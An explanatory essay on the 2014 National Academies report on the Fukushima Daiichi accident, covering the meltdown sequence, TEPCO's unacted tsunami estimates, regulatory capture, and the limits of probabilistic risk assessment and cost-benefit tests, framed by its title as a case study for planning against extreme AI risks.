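# The 2014 National Academies report on the Fukushima accident and planning for extreme AI risks

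## The accident and the report

The National Research Council released *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* in July 2014. The Council was the working arm of the US National Academies, private bodies that advise the federal government on science and engineering. The report covers the March 2011 reactor meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and what American nuclear plants should change because of them. Writers on AI safety have since used the report and the accident as a case study of how companies and regulators handle tail risk, the risk from outcomes that people judge improbable but that would be extremely harmful.

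### Who asked for the report, and what it covers

The request for the study grew out of widespread worry, in the weeks after the accident, about the pools of spent fuel in the wrecked reactor buildings. A federal commission on nuclear waste, which was then finishing its work, recommended that the National Academy of Sciences study the accident. Congress agreed and directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and oversees American reactors, to commission the study. The NRC therefore paid for a study that reviewed its own rules.

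A committee of 21 experts wrote the report. Its chair, Norman Neureiter of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, knew Japan well but had no experience in the nuclear industry. The vice chair, B. John Garrick, had spent his career assessing risks at nuclear plants. The committee met 39 times, once in Tokyo, and visited three of the plants that the tsunami hit.

The committee had four tasks:

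- to establish the causes of the accident;
- to revisit earlier Academy findings on spent fuel;
- to draw lessons for plant systems and operations;
- to draw lessons for regulation, including how regulators choose the events that plants must withstand.

The committee was not to make policy recommendations based on nontechnical value judgments, such as those about cost or public acceptability. So it could recommend ways to make plants safer, but not say how much a country should pay for the extra safety.

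The committee postponed the spent fuel task because security clearances came late and it lost two meetings to the federal budget cuts and shutdown of 2013. The National Academies covered spent fuel storage and nearly all of the security questions in a second phase, published as *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2016).

Three chapters of the 2014 report deal with the accident itself. *Background on Japanese and U.S. Nuclear Plants* describes how the reactors and their cooling systems work. *Great East Japan Earthquake and Tsunami and Impacts on Japanese Nuclear Plants* compares five coastal plants, and *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* reconstructs events at the plant that melted down. The committee relied mostly on facts from investigations that Japanese bodies and the plant's owner had already published.

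### Some terms

To be licensed, a nuclear plant must be built to withstand a set of hypothetical events, called design-basis events, without losing the functions that protect the public. A beyond-design-basis event could exceed what the plant was designed for and disable those functions. Such events can have causes other than natural disasters. The National Research Council committee also counts Three Mile Island (1979), which began with a stuck valve, and Chernobyl (1986), which began with operators' actions, as beyond-design-basis accidents. The committee reserves the term "extreme event" for very large natural events, such as earthquakes and floods, that occur once every few centuries to millennia.

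Defence in depth means using several redundant or independent safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. A nuclear plant, for example, draws power from outside through several separate lines. If they all fail, diesel generators start up, at least two for each reactor. If the generators also fail, batteries can run the most important instruments and valves for about eight hours. Defence in depth works only if the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason.

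### How the accident unfolded

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the northeast coast of Japan. Fukushima Daiichi, which the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and operated, had six reactors. Units 1, 2 and 3, which were running, shut down automatically as designed. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for maintenance.

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat as radioactive material in it decays. Just after shutdown, this decay heat can reach about 6 percent of full power, or roughly 80 megawatts for Unit 1, the smallest of the six. If nothing carries the heat away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel melts.

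The shaking brought down a transmission tower and wrecked equipment in a substation, so the plant lost all outside power. The diesel generators started within about a minute, and everything worked for about fifty minutes.

The first official tsunami warning, three minutes after the earthquake, was for a wave of 3 m, and the second was for 6 m. The third, for 10 m or more, went out at 15:30, after the first wave had already reached the plant. The main wave, about 13 m high, followed at about 15:36. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at an elevation of 10 m, and the plant's original permits were based on a tsunami of about 3 m. Water entered the buildings through doorways, air intakes, hatches and the gaps around pipes and cables. Much of the vital equipment was at low elevations, including the diesel generators of Units 1 to 5 at 2 m and the seawater pumps at 4 m.

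The plant's layers of defence failed together when a single flood disabled most of its backup power, which came from 13 diesel generators and batteries. Units 1 to 5 lost alternating current (AC), which drives the large pumps and many valves, within five minutes. Units 1, 2 and 4 soon also lost direct current (DC), the battery supply that runs the instruments and control circuits. The control rooms went dark. Operators read the emergency manuals by flashlight and found that they were written for working gauges and switches and did not cover accidents caused by an earthquake or tsunami.

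Staff had to rely on ad hoc response, the committee's term for emergency action that people improvise without a plan or training. They took batteries from their own cars to power gauges and valves, and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors. Because a fire engine cannot pump water into a reactor at full pressure, operators first had to release steam from the reactor vessel into the containment, the sealed structure around it, and then vent the containment to the open air. They then had to add water quickly, because releasing steam also lowers the water level over the fuel. Without power, they had to do much of this by finding and turning valves by hand in dark, increasingly radioactive buildings. Venting at Unit 1 did not begin until the afternoon of 12 March, when pressure in the containment had reached almost twice the design value.

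All three reactors melted, at very different times. The hours below count from the earthquake.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery power lost | 1 | 1 | about 36 |
| Core damage (estimate) | 4 to 7 | 75 to 85 | 36 to 40 |
| Hydrogen explosion | 24.8 | none | 68.2 |

The hydrogen formed when the zirconium tubes that hold the fuel overheated and reacted with steam, which also released more heat. According to computer simulations, Unit 1 produced about 900 kg of hydrogen. The gas leaked out of the containment and exploded in the building around it. Unit 4 exploded as well, on 15 March, although its reactor held no fuel. Its hydrogen had apparently come from Unit 3 through linked ventilation ducts.

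The explosions also set back efforts to save the other units. The Unit 1 explosion damaged cables that workers had prepared for Unit 3, and the Unit 3 explosion destroyed a fire engine and hoses and stopped work at Unit 2. The spent fuel in Unit 4's pool stayed under water, partly by luck. According to a model in the second phase of the National Academies' study, the water would have dropped below the top of the fuel if more had not leaked in from a neighbouring compartment.

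About 78,000 people had to leave the zone within 20 km of the plant, and another 62,000 left the ring from 20 to 30 km. The accident released less than 15 percent as much radioactive material into the air as Chernobyl did.

### The race between the valves

Units 1 and 2 lost AC and DC power within minutes of each other, but their circuits failed in a different order. As a result, Unit 1's core was melting that evening, while Unit 2's stayed intact for three days.

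Unit 1 had an isolation condenser. Steam rises from the reactor into pipes that run through a large tank of cool water, condenses there, and flows back down by gravity. The system needs no pump and no electricity so long as its valves are open. Each of its two loops has four valves, two inside the containment that run on AC and two outside that run on DC. A separate control circuit, with its own DC supply, detects broken pipes. If that circuit loses power, it signals all four valves to close, as it would for a broken pipe. The designers meant this as a failsafe, since an open valve on a broken pipe would let radioactive steam escape.

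A valve needs power to close, however, and takes 20 to 30 seconds to do it. So the outcome depends on the order of events:

- If the control circuit dies while the valves still have power, they close, and the cooling stops.
- If the valves lose power first, they stay where they are, and the cooling goes on.

At Unit 1 the valves apparently closed fully or most of the way. Nobody could reach the two inside the containment, or reopen them from outside without AC power. The second loop did not help because an operator had shut one of its valves before the tsunami, following the normal procedure for keeping the reactor from cooling too fast.

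Unit 2 was luckier. The operators had started its cooling system, a pump that runs on steam from the reactor, just before the power failed. The system's valves had a failsafe circuit similar to Unit 1's, but they seem to have lost power before it could close them. They stayed open, and the pump ran for almost three days, though nobody could control it. The committee later wrote of the "subtle failsafe logic" at Unit 1 and the fortunate timing at Unit 2.

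The evidence for Unit 1 is indirect. The National Research Council committee credits a retired General Electric engineer with the inference that the control circuit failed first. This doesn't quite fit the committee's own timeline, in which Unit 1 lost AC power at 15:37 and DC power at 15:46, though one DC circuit may well have failed before the rest. There is firmer evidence that the condenser did little, because its tank was still 65 percent full when inspectors measured it after the accident, compared with a normal 80 percent. The committee accepts that no one will know the position of the inner valves for certain until someone can go in and look.

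The people at the plant could not tell whether either system was working, and at first they were wrong about both. Unit 1's operators assumed that their condenser was working. The site's emergency centre doubted that Unit 2's pump was running and thought Unit 2 was in more serious trouble. When some battery power returned to Unit 1 at about 18:00, the operators saw that a valve that should have been open was closed. By 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser had stopped. The emergency centre did not fully understand this until 23:50. In the meantime, Unit 1's request for batteries, which the operators needed to lower the reactor's pressure, went unanswered for hours.

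Unit 2's core melted even though it had three days of cooling that Unit 1 did not have, so the valves alone did not determine whether a reactor melted. By the time Unit 2's pump stopped on 14 March, the available fire engines were in use at Units 1 and 3, and an explosion had just wrecked the site around it.

### Three plants, one tsunami

Other plants on the same coast survived the earthquake and tsunami. The most useful comparisons are Onagawa, which belonged to another company, and Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO plant 12 km south of Daiichi. The figures are from the National Research Council.

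| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daini | Fukushima Daiichi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from epicentre | 80 km | 160 km | 150 km |
| Estimated tsunami height | 13 m | 9 m | 13 m |
| Height of main site | 14.8 m | 12 m | 10 m (Units 1–4) |
| Outside power lines still working | 1 of 5 | 1 of 4 | none |
| Outcome | safe shutdown by 12 March | safe shutdown, 12–15 March | three meltdowns |

Onagawa was much nearer the epicentre than Daiichi and the wave there was as high, but the plant stood almost 5 m higher. The committee credits good design. The margin was still thin, because the earthquake lowered the nearby coast by more than a metre, and water got into one basement and disabled two diesel generators.

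Daini came closer to disaster, because the wave flooded the southern end of the site and knocked out most of the generators and seawater pumps. But one outside power line and the batteries kept working, so the operators could still read their instruments and use the controls. Over the next 36 hours they kept the reactors cool while other staff replaced damaged motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary power cable. Daiichi stood too low to escape the flood and lost all its outside power lines.

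Losing outside power was not enough to cause a meltdown. Two other coastal plants, Higashidori and Tokai Daini, lost every outside line and reached or kept a safe state on their diesel generators. Daiichi lost its outside lines too, and then the flood disabled its backups. The quality of the staff does not seem to explain the outcome either. The committee presumed that operators at Daini and Daiichi had the same training, and it called the difference between them a "cliff edge" because the training served well while some power remained but covered almost nothing once all of it was gone. Daini's staff also faced less flooding and no explosions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one factor.

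### The main lessons

Among the factors that made the accident so severe, the committee listed first the failure of TEPCO and its regulator to protect vital equipment from flooding despite mounting evidence of the danger. Its lessons for the United States come under six headings:

1. Plant operators and regulators should seek out new information about hazards and act on it in good time.
2. Plants need better equipment, resources and training, so that staff can improvise effectively in a severe accident.
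3. The industry and the NRC should get better at assessing the risks from beyond-design-basis events.
4. The NRC should make more use of modern risk concepts in its safety rules.
5. Emergency services should check whether they could handle a nuclear accident in the middle of a regional disaster.
6. The industry and its regulator should strengthen their safety culture, the shared values and practices by which an organisation puts safety ahead of competing goals.

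## Why warnings of a large tsunami were not acted on

The committee's first lesson, about acting on new information, comes from TEPCO's estimates of the height of the largest tsunami it expected at Fukushima Daiichi. Three times between 2002 and 2009, TEPCO calculated a higher figure than the one it was using. It improved the plant's protection after two of these calculations, but not after the one in 2008, which showed by far the largest increase.

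### Four decades of estimates

When TEPCO planned the Daiichi plant in the 1960s, engineers commonly used records of past tsunamis to decide how large a wave to expect. TEPCO chose the tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, which gave a height of 3.1 m. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) published a more demanding method, in which engineers modelled the faults behind past tsunamis, varied the details of each fault in computer simulations, and looked for a wave higher than any on record. The method still started from places where large tsunamis were known to have begun.

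The National Research Council committee set out the estimates for Daiichi as follows. Heights are in metres above a local harbour's reference level.

| Year | Basis | Wave height | TEPCO's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1966–72 | 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 | original permits |
| 2002 | JSCE method | 5.7 | raised seawater pumps |
| 2007 | disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7–5.0 | none, since 5.7 was higher |
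| 2008 | trial: magnitude 8.2 earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 | called for more study |
| 2008 | trial: model of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7–9.2 | called for more study |
| 2009 | JSCE method, new seabed and tide data | 6.1 | raised seawater pumps |

The first trial calculation of 2008 was based on a 2002 publication by a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. Its experts had concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. The second calculation used a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which geologists know partly from the deposits it left inland. Interest in the Jogan tsunami had grown after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, and TEPCO's own survey had found deposits north of the plant, at elevations of up to 4 m, but none to the south.

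A wave can climb higher on land than its height at the shore. In the first trial, the water reached 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, where the ground stood at 10 m. In 2011 it reached 15.5 m. The match is partly luck, because the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, with about sixteen times the seismic moment (a measure of how much of the fault moved, and how far) of the magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the trial. The 2011 wave itself was also higher, at about 13 m. TEPCO had calculated that an earthquake smaller than the one in 2011 could put several metres of water around its reactors, but it had not predicted the 2011 earthquake.

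### TEPCO's reasons for waiting

TEPCO staff gave the committee three reasons for not acting on the trial results. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Neither the JSCE nor government agencies believed a large tsunami could start there. Nobody had yet established where the Jogan tsunami came from, so TEPCO wanted more surveys of the deposits the tsunami had left.

The first reason is weak because such events are so rare. In 2001 a group of geologists estimated that very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years, and by then more than 1,100 years had passed since the Jogan tsunami. If such tsunamis strike at random, once every 1,000 years on average, there is about a 74 percent chance that three centuries of good records would contain none, and about a 4 percent chance that one would strike during a plant's 40 years of operation.

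The second reason was better supported, though it was hard to reconcile with the 2002 conclusion that TEPCO had just used in its own calculation. Other official work was consistent with TEPCO's position. The national hazard map of 2005 put the largest likely earthquake off Fukushima and neighbouring Miyagi at magnitude 7.7 to 8.0. The 2009 map divided the region into five zones and did not include the possibility that one earthquake might rupture several of them. The 2011 earthquake ruptured about 500 km of fault. Some seismologists had argued in 2007 and 2008 that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen at any subduction zone, where one plate slides under another, but Japan's disaster planners do not seem to have considered their work.

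Third, more research would have helped, but it was not going to finish soon. In 2009 TEPCO and other operators asked the JSCE to review its fault models. TEPCO expected the review to take about three years, with a new method to follow in 2013. The companies would have waited for that method before recalculating their wave heights and, if necessary, starting to build.

The committee called TEPCO's lack of urgency "puzzling", because the company was not generally slow to act. After an earthquake in 2007 disrupted another of its plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, TEPCO gave Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-suppression system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. The committee did not explain the difference. TEPCO may have acted more readily after the 2007 earthquake because it had damaged the company's own business, whereas the Jogan tsunami was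 inferred from old sand deposits.

Cost may also have mattered, because keeping out a 10 m wave might have meant rebuilding the harbour front. But the committee listed less disruptive measures, such as sealing the entrances to buildings, raising the generators, batteries and switching equipment, or putting extra backup equipment on higher ground. It conceded that these might not have been enough against the actual tsunami. They might still have limited the damage and given the operators more time to restore power. At Fukushima Daini, a partial power supply was enough to save the plant.

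### Where the chain broke

The committee turned this history into Finding 3.1, which it called the overarching lesson of the accident. The finding has three steps:

1. Operators and regulators must keep looking for new scientific information about hazards.
2. They must include it in their risk assessments.
3. They must take timely countermeasures when it substantially changes the risk.

TEPCO completed the first step by surveying deposits and following the research. It only half completed the second, because it did the calculation but treated it as a trial. Its next revision, in 2009, went back to the older method and a wave of 6.1 m. The third step failed completely. All three steps had worked in 2002 and 2009, when the increase was small and raising some pumps was enough, but the process failed when the new figure was higher than the ground the reactors stood on.

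Finding 3.1 does not specify how strong the evidence must be before a company has to act, so TEPCO could have replied that it was still on the second step. The committee's list of cheaper measures suggests scaling the response to the strength of the evidence. Evidence too weak to justify a new sea wall can still justify watertight doors. The committee also wrote, in its chapter on plant operations, that Fukushima had shown the value of informed views from outside the circle of decision makers. The National Research Council recommended obtaining such views for American plants through independent peer review.

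### Was the tsunami foreseeable?

Lee Clarke, a risk expert at Rutgers University, thought the committee was too mild. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Fukushima study emphasizes unthinkable US nuclear disasters*, he objected that the tone of its report made the accident seem unpredictable, as though it had surprised reasonable people, "and it shouldn't have."

The committee had written that the accident "was not a technical surprise and was in fact anticipated" by earlier studies, a sentence that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors nuclear safety, highlighted in its commentary. But those studies dealt with what happens inside a reactor after the power fails, so the sentence answers only part of Clarke's objection. One of them, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1981, found that training and procedures had not prepared operators for a prolonged blackout.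 The committee had also written of "mounting evidence" about the wave itself, which suggests that it did not consider the wave a surprise either. It wrote that judging TEPCO's preparations was not its task, which may be why Clarke found the tone weak.

In 2025, Japanese courts cleared TEPCO's former executives in two cases, one of them criminal. According to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, a critical account from a Japanese anti-nuclear group, public prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a review panel voted twice to override them. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted three executives over the deaths of 44 hospital patients during the evacuation, among other things. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019. Newsday reported that on 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of two of them final (the third had died),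 on the ground that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size.

Shareholders brought the other case. They argued that the company could have prevented the disaster by steps such as placing an emergency power source on higher ground, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025). In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court agreed and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, or $90 billion. The judges wrote that the four "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety", according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on 6 June 2025.

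Both cases depended largely on the government assessment of 2002. The criminal trial court doubted that anyone could treat it as "objectively reliable". The district court in the shareholders' case found it "scientifically credible", and so held that the executives could have foreseen a massive tsunami. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) explains that the High Court disagreed, holding that the assessment did not give the executives enough reason to prepare for so large a wave. According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, the High Court also reasoned that the data available at the time had given the executives no sense of urgency. The committee had found this lack of urgency puzzling.

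The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. One of their lawyers, Hiroyuki Kawai, called the ruling illogical. He argued that nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even now, so under the ruling nobody could ever be liable for neglecting them. The objection is serious, although the High Court ruled on one piece of evidence and did not rule out that other evidence could be enough. In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Hamabe asks more broadly how much liability directors should bear for extremely unlikely and extremely damaging accidents.

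Evacuees have also sued the state for failing to regulate TEPCO properly. The Supreme Court rejected such claims in June 2022, over one judge's detailed dissent, and lower courts have followed its ruling. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court found the state not liable but ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen in total to some of a group of 221 evacuees, who had sought 2.9 billion. According to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, the court reasoned that even if the government had used its powers over TEPCO, it would hardly have prevented the accident. This argument differs from the claim that the tsunami was unforeseeable, and it has some support in the committee's own admission that the cheaper protections might have failed.

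The rulings do not refute Finding 3.1, because a court needs stronger evidence to punish or ruin people for ignoring a warning than a safety engineer needs to seal some doors. The rulings are much harder to reconcile with the conclusion of Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry and called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented."

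### Safety culture and the captured regulator

The National Research Council committee was not asked to examine safety culture, but it added a chapter on the subject because it came to see Japan's weak safety culture as an important cause of the accident. International Atomic Energy Agency advisers had introduced the idea in 1986 to help explain Chernobyl, and Japan had since signed a treaty that committed it to giving safety priority. The committee found that both TEPCO and its main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), fell short of that standard in practice.

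The committee also pointed to TEPCO's record of deception. The company admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, and committing fraud in safety inspections at Daiichi in 1993 and 1994. TEPCO and the regulators had also missed a chance to learn from the United States, which had published requirements for handling beyond-design-basis events. Japanese regulators did not pass these requirements on to the power companies, and TEPCO did not find out about them on its own.

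NISA was in a poor position to correct any of this. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad and also issued the plants' licences. The government maintained that the law kept NISA's work separate, but retiring officials took jobs in private companies (*amakudari*, "descent from heaven") and industry experts moved into government or advisory posts (*amaagari*, "ascent to heaven"). Some of this was hard to avoid, since few people outside the industry understood reactors. NISA lacked full-time technical experts and relied largely on current and retired industry engineers to write its rules.

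The committee accepted the conclusion of Japanese investigators and outside analysts that the regulator had been subject to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies get a regulator to put their interests ahead of the public's. Capture helps explain why TEPCO could keep studying its 2008 results without acting on them. A regulator with its own tsunami experts could have asked for watertight doors while the study continued.

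Officials, regulators and companies also insisted that nuclear power was completely safe. This "safety myth" discouraged open discussion of risk. It may also have made improvements awkward, because adding flood protection would imply that a plant had not been completely safe. TEPCO later conceded that its nuclear managers had been "stuck on probability of risk" and had not tried to face the regulator and the public squarely.

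There is good evidence of how the regulatory system worked, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the accident. The committee relied mostly on other people's inquiries, and the falsified reports were at least ten years old by 2008. The Onagawa plant, which stood high enough to escape the flood, operated under the same national system. Najmedin Meshkati, the committee's technical adviser, told The Christian Science Monitor that Onagawa's operators had "a different mindset" from TEPCO's executives. If he is right, a weak regulator allowed TEPCO's inaction but did not make it inevitable.

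In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with a more independent body, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and restricted its staff from moving to the nuclear industry or the ministries that promote it. Problems with hazard data have continued. Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reports that two executives resigned amid a scandal over tampering with earthquake data.

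### Safety culture in the United States

The committee did not formally assess American safety culture, but it found that much of the system was voluntary. In 2011 the NRC published a policy statement with nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude and the freedom to raise concerns without retaliation. The statement contains no specific steps, and because it is not a regulation, plants do not have to adopt it.

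The U.S. nuclear industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO teams spend about two weeks at each plant every two years and give it a numerical rating. A high rating earns a discount on liability insurance, but David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that companies still have little incentive to spend money preparing for rare disasters, because federal law protects them from the cost of accidents. INPO does not publish its findings because it believes confidentiality makes plant staff more candid. As a result, the public cannot tell how serious a problem is or whether anyone has fixed it. The committee recommended more openness, with care not to discourage people from reporting problems.

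Some evidence links safety culture to measurable performance. INPO surveyed staff at 63 plants, 97 percent of those operating, with an average of 46 respondents at each and a response rate of 48 percent. In 2012, Morrow and Barnes compared the answers with plant records. Plants' overall scores correlated significantly with the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, hours of forced outage and inspection findings in the same period. The researchers cautioned that further work was needed to show whether the correlations last, whether the same factors appear in later surveys, and whether different factors affect different kinds of performance. The results are also weak evidence about cases like TEPCO's, because they concern everyday operations, and a plant whose sea wall is too low can still run smoothly for decades.

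The committee's members disagreed about whether the NRC was independent enough. Some saw signs of regulatory capture and cited the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where in 2002 workers found a cavity about 15 cm deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about 1 cm thick still held back the coolant. The NRC had let the plant run until a scheduled shutdown despite strong indications that the plant was breaking the rules. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had come to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would close a plant. TEPCO had demanded similar proof of the tsunami risk before it would act.

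These members also worried about pressure from Congress. Senator Pete Domenici wrote that he had threatened in the late 1990s to cut the NRC's budget unless it cooperated more with the industry. The agency then gave companies a larger role in its work and let them adopt guidelines for severe accidents voluntarily. After Fukushima, an NRC task force found that plants had applied the guidelines inconsistently.

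Other members replied that Davis-Besse had happened more than ten years earlier, that the NRC had fined the company and tightened its inspections, and that lobbying is a normal part of American rulemaking. They noted that the NRC had ordered stronger containment vents after Fukushima even though the change failed the agency's own cost-benefit test. All the members agreed on the recommendation that the NRC's leaders must maintain its independence. Allison Macfarlane, then the agency's chair, said that independence required confidence that nobody would overturn its safety decisions for political reasons.

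That confidence has become harder to sustain. In 2014 the committee described the NRC as an agency outside the executive branch that answered to Congress. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review. In May he ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had acted without cause. Faster licensing does not in itself make reactors less safe, but the committee warned that a loss of independence is hard to detect and may come to light only after an accident, citing the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 as an example.

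## Assessing, regulating and preparing for events beyond the design basis

In Finding 5.3, the National Research Council committee concluded that beyond-design-basis accidents, such as the one the tsunami caused, account for most of the risk of core damage at nuclear plants. It based this conclusion on four decades of analysis and operating experience. The committee called the traditional approach to regulation "clearly inadequate" for preventing meltdowns and limiting their consequences.

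### A fixed list of accidents

The traditional approach relies on a list of design-basis events, such as a burst coolant pipe. The designer has to show by calculation that the plant would cope with each one. The method is deterministic, meaning that it assumes each accident happens and doesn't consider how likely it is. It shows clearly whether the plant would cope with the listed accidents, but it doesn't assess any others.

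Finding 5.3 is partly true by definition. If designers do their work well, a plant survives every event in its design basis, and only an event beyond it can melt the core. The finding matters because regulators required so little for those events. According to *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history the NRC published in 2025, only a few requirements, such as emergency planning, directly addressed severe accidents. The NRC assumed that defence in depth made these accidents too improbable to need more, but at Fukushima Daiichi one flood disabled most of the backups at once.

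From 1962, American regulators did consider meltdowns when judging a proposed site, by assuming that much of the core had melted and that the containment had held. But the designers of the cooling systems worked from the separate list of lesser accidents. At Three Mile Island, malfunctions and operators' actions turned an operating disturbance into a core melt within hours, which cast doubt on that division. The NRC then began requiring protection against hydrogen explosions. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all its regulatory work, as far as methods and data allowed.

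### Three questions about risk

In a PRA, analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They list events that could start an accident and trace what happens as each safeguard works or fails. They then estimate the frequency and harm of each resulting sequence. Multiplying the two and summing over all sequences gives the expected harm per year.

This changes which threats look serious. Suppose a tsunami high enough to flood Daiichi's reactors came once in 1,000 years on average, roughly the interval geologists had estimated for very large tsunamis on that coast, and every such flood melted a core. Floods alone would then cause core damage at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, 50 times the accident rate that NRC staff assumed for an American reactor in an analysis after Fukushima. TEPCO could have included the Jogan tsunami in such a calculation, with a suitably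 uncertain frequency, without first settling where the tsunami began.

Every American plant already had a PRA of some kind, although the NRC required one only for new plants. The committee wanted the industry to extend these assessments, above all to extreme external events. Its examples included solar storms, like the one that brought down Quebec's power grid in 1989, and underwater landslides. A past landslide off Virginia and North Carolina moved about 150 cubic kilometres of sediment. A similar one could cause a large tsunami on the East Coast, and nobody can predict when it will happen.

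Existing PRAs also generally treated each reactor separately, even at plants with several. If three reactors each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of an accident each year, and the accidents are independent, the chance of all three in the same year is about 1 in 125 trillion. If one flood can disable all three, the chance is close to that of the flood. An accident at one reactor can also damage others at the site, as the explosions at Daiichi did, and staff and fire engines have to be divided among them.

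A third weakness of PRAs was their treatment of human performance. Predicting how well a tired crew will make decisions in the dark, with gauges that may be wrong, is much harder than counting how often a pump fails to start. The committee wanted PRAs to cover how individuals, teams and organisations make decisions under those conditions.

Finally, the committee asked analysts to state how uncertain their probabilities are. Suppose that experts think a flood has either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and consider the two equally likely. The average is about 1 in 2,000, because nearly all of it comes from the higher figure. An analyst who recorded only a middle estimate of 1 in 10,000 would understate the risk by a factor of five, and might drop the flood from the assessment altogether. The committee warned against screening out extreme events in this way without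 good reason.

### What a risk assessment can miss

The committee included B. John Garrick, a pioneer of nuclear PRA, but it acknowledged the method's limits. PRAs are expensive, and the industry and the NRC might struggle to find enough people to extend them. Existing PRAs generally did not account well for sabotage or for human error in design, construction and maintenance. In *Initial Comments on NAS’s Report “Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident”*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) compared this to balancing a chequebook with some deposits and withdrawals missing.

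A PRA is also limited to the events its analysts think to include. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who led the Japanese parliament's inquiry, told the committee in Tokyo that the problem was how to identify events that are not rare but that nobody has recognised, rather than how to estimate rare ones. A PRA that omits such an event can still produce a reassuringly low estimate of total risk, and more precise probabilities for the other events do not correct the omission.

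Kurokawa's remark fits some of the failures inside the plant better than it fits the tsunami, which TEPCO had recognised as possible and whose height it had calculated. Units 1, 2 and 3 had dampers that seem to have stopped hydrogen from flowing back into the units through the ventilation ducts. TEPCO had not installed any at Unit 4 because it considered them unnecessary, and Unit 4 exploded. The designers had not foreseen another interaction at Units 1 and 2, where the position of the cooling systems' valves depended on the timing of the signal to close them and the loss of the power that moved them.

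For these reasons the committee recommended outside peer review of the assessments, and noted that defence in depth remained the main strategy for nuclear safety. Extra safeguards can help even against accidents nobody has imagined. The committee also warned that PRAs can replace judgment if people use them mechanically. Its main example was how the NRC decides whether an upgrade is worth the money.

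### What an accident would cost

When the NRC wants to impose a change on a plant it has already licensed, it usually has to carry out a backfit analysis. Its staff estimate what the change would cost the company and the agency, and compare that with the value of the harm it would prevent. The NRC can skip the comparison if it decides the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.

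After Fukushima, NRC staff applied this test to filtered vents for reactors of the Daiichi type. When operators vent the containment in a meltdown, a filter would catch much of the radioactive material on the way out. The staff modelled an accident at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The National Research Council committee set out the calculation:

- The accident would cost about $6 billion, of which filtered vents would save $3.7 billion.
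- Such an accident would happen once in 50,000 years of operation, so the vents would save $74,000 a year on average.
- The reactor would run for another 25 years, equivalent to 17.6 years after discounting future savings at 3 percent a year.
- The total benefit was therefore $1.3 million per reactor, against a cost of $15 million.

The committee then added up the likely costs of the real accident, including about $50 billion in compensation, $25 billion to $51 billion for decontaminating land, $20 billion for cleaning up the site, and $100 billion for fuel to replace the power from Japan's idle nuclear plants. The total could exceed $200 billion, about 33 times the NRC's figure for Peach Bottom.

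An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that an upgrade costs $15 million and reduces the frequency of accidents by 1 in 100,000 a year for 20 years. Ignoring discounting, its value is the cost of an accident × 1/100,000 × 20:

| Assumed cost of an accident | Value of the upgrade | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 billion | $1.2 million | fails the test |
| $198 billion (33 times as much) | $39.6 million | passes |

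The upgrade breaks even at an accident cost of $75 billion. The plant and the upgrade are the same in both rows, so the decision depends only on what the analyst counts as a cost.

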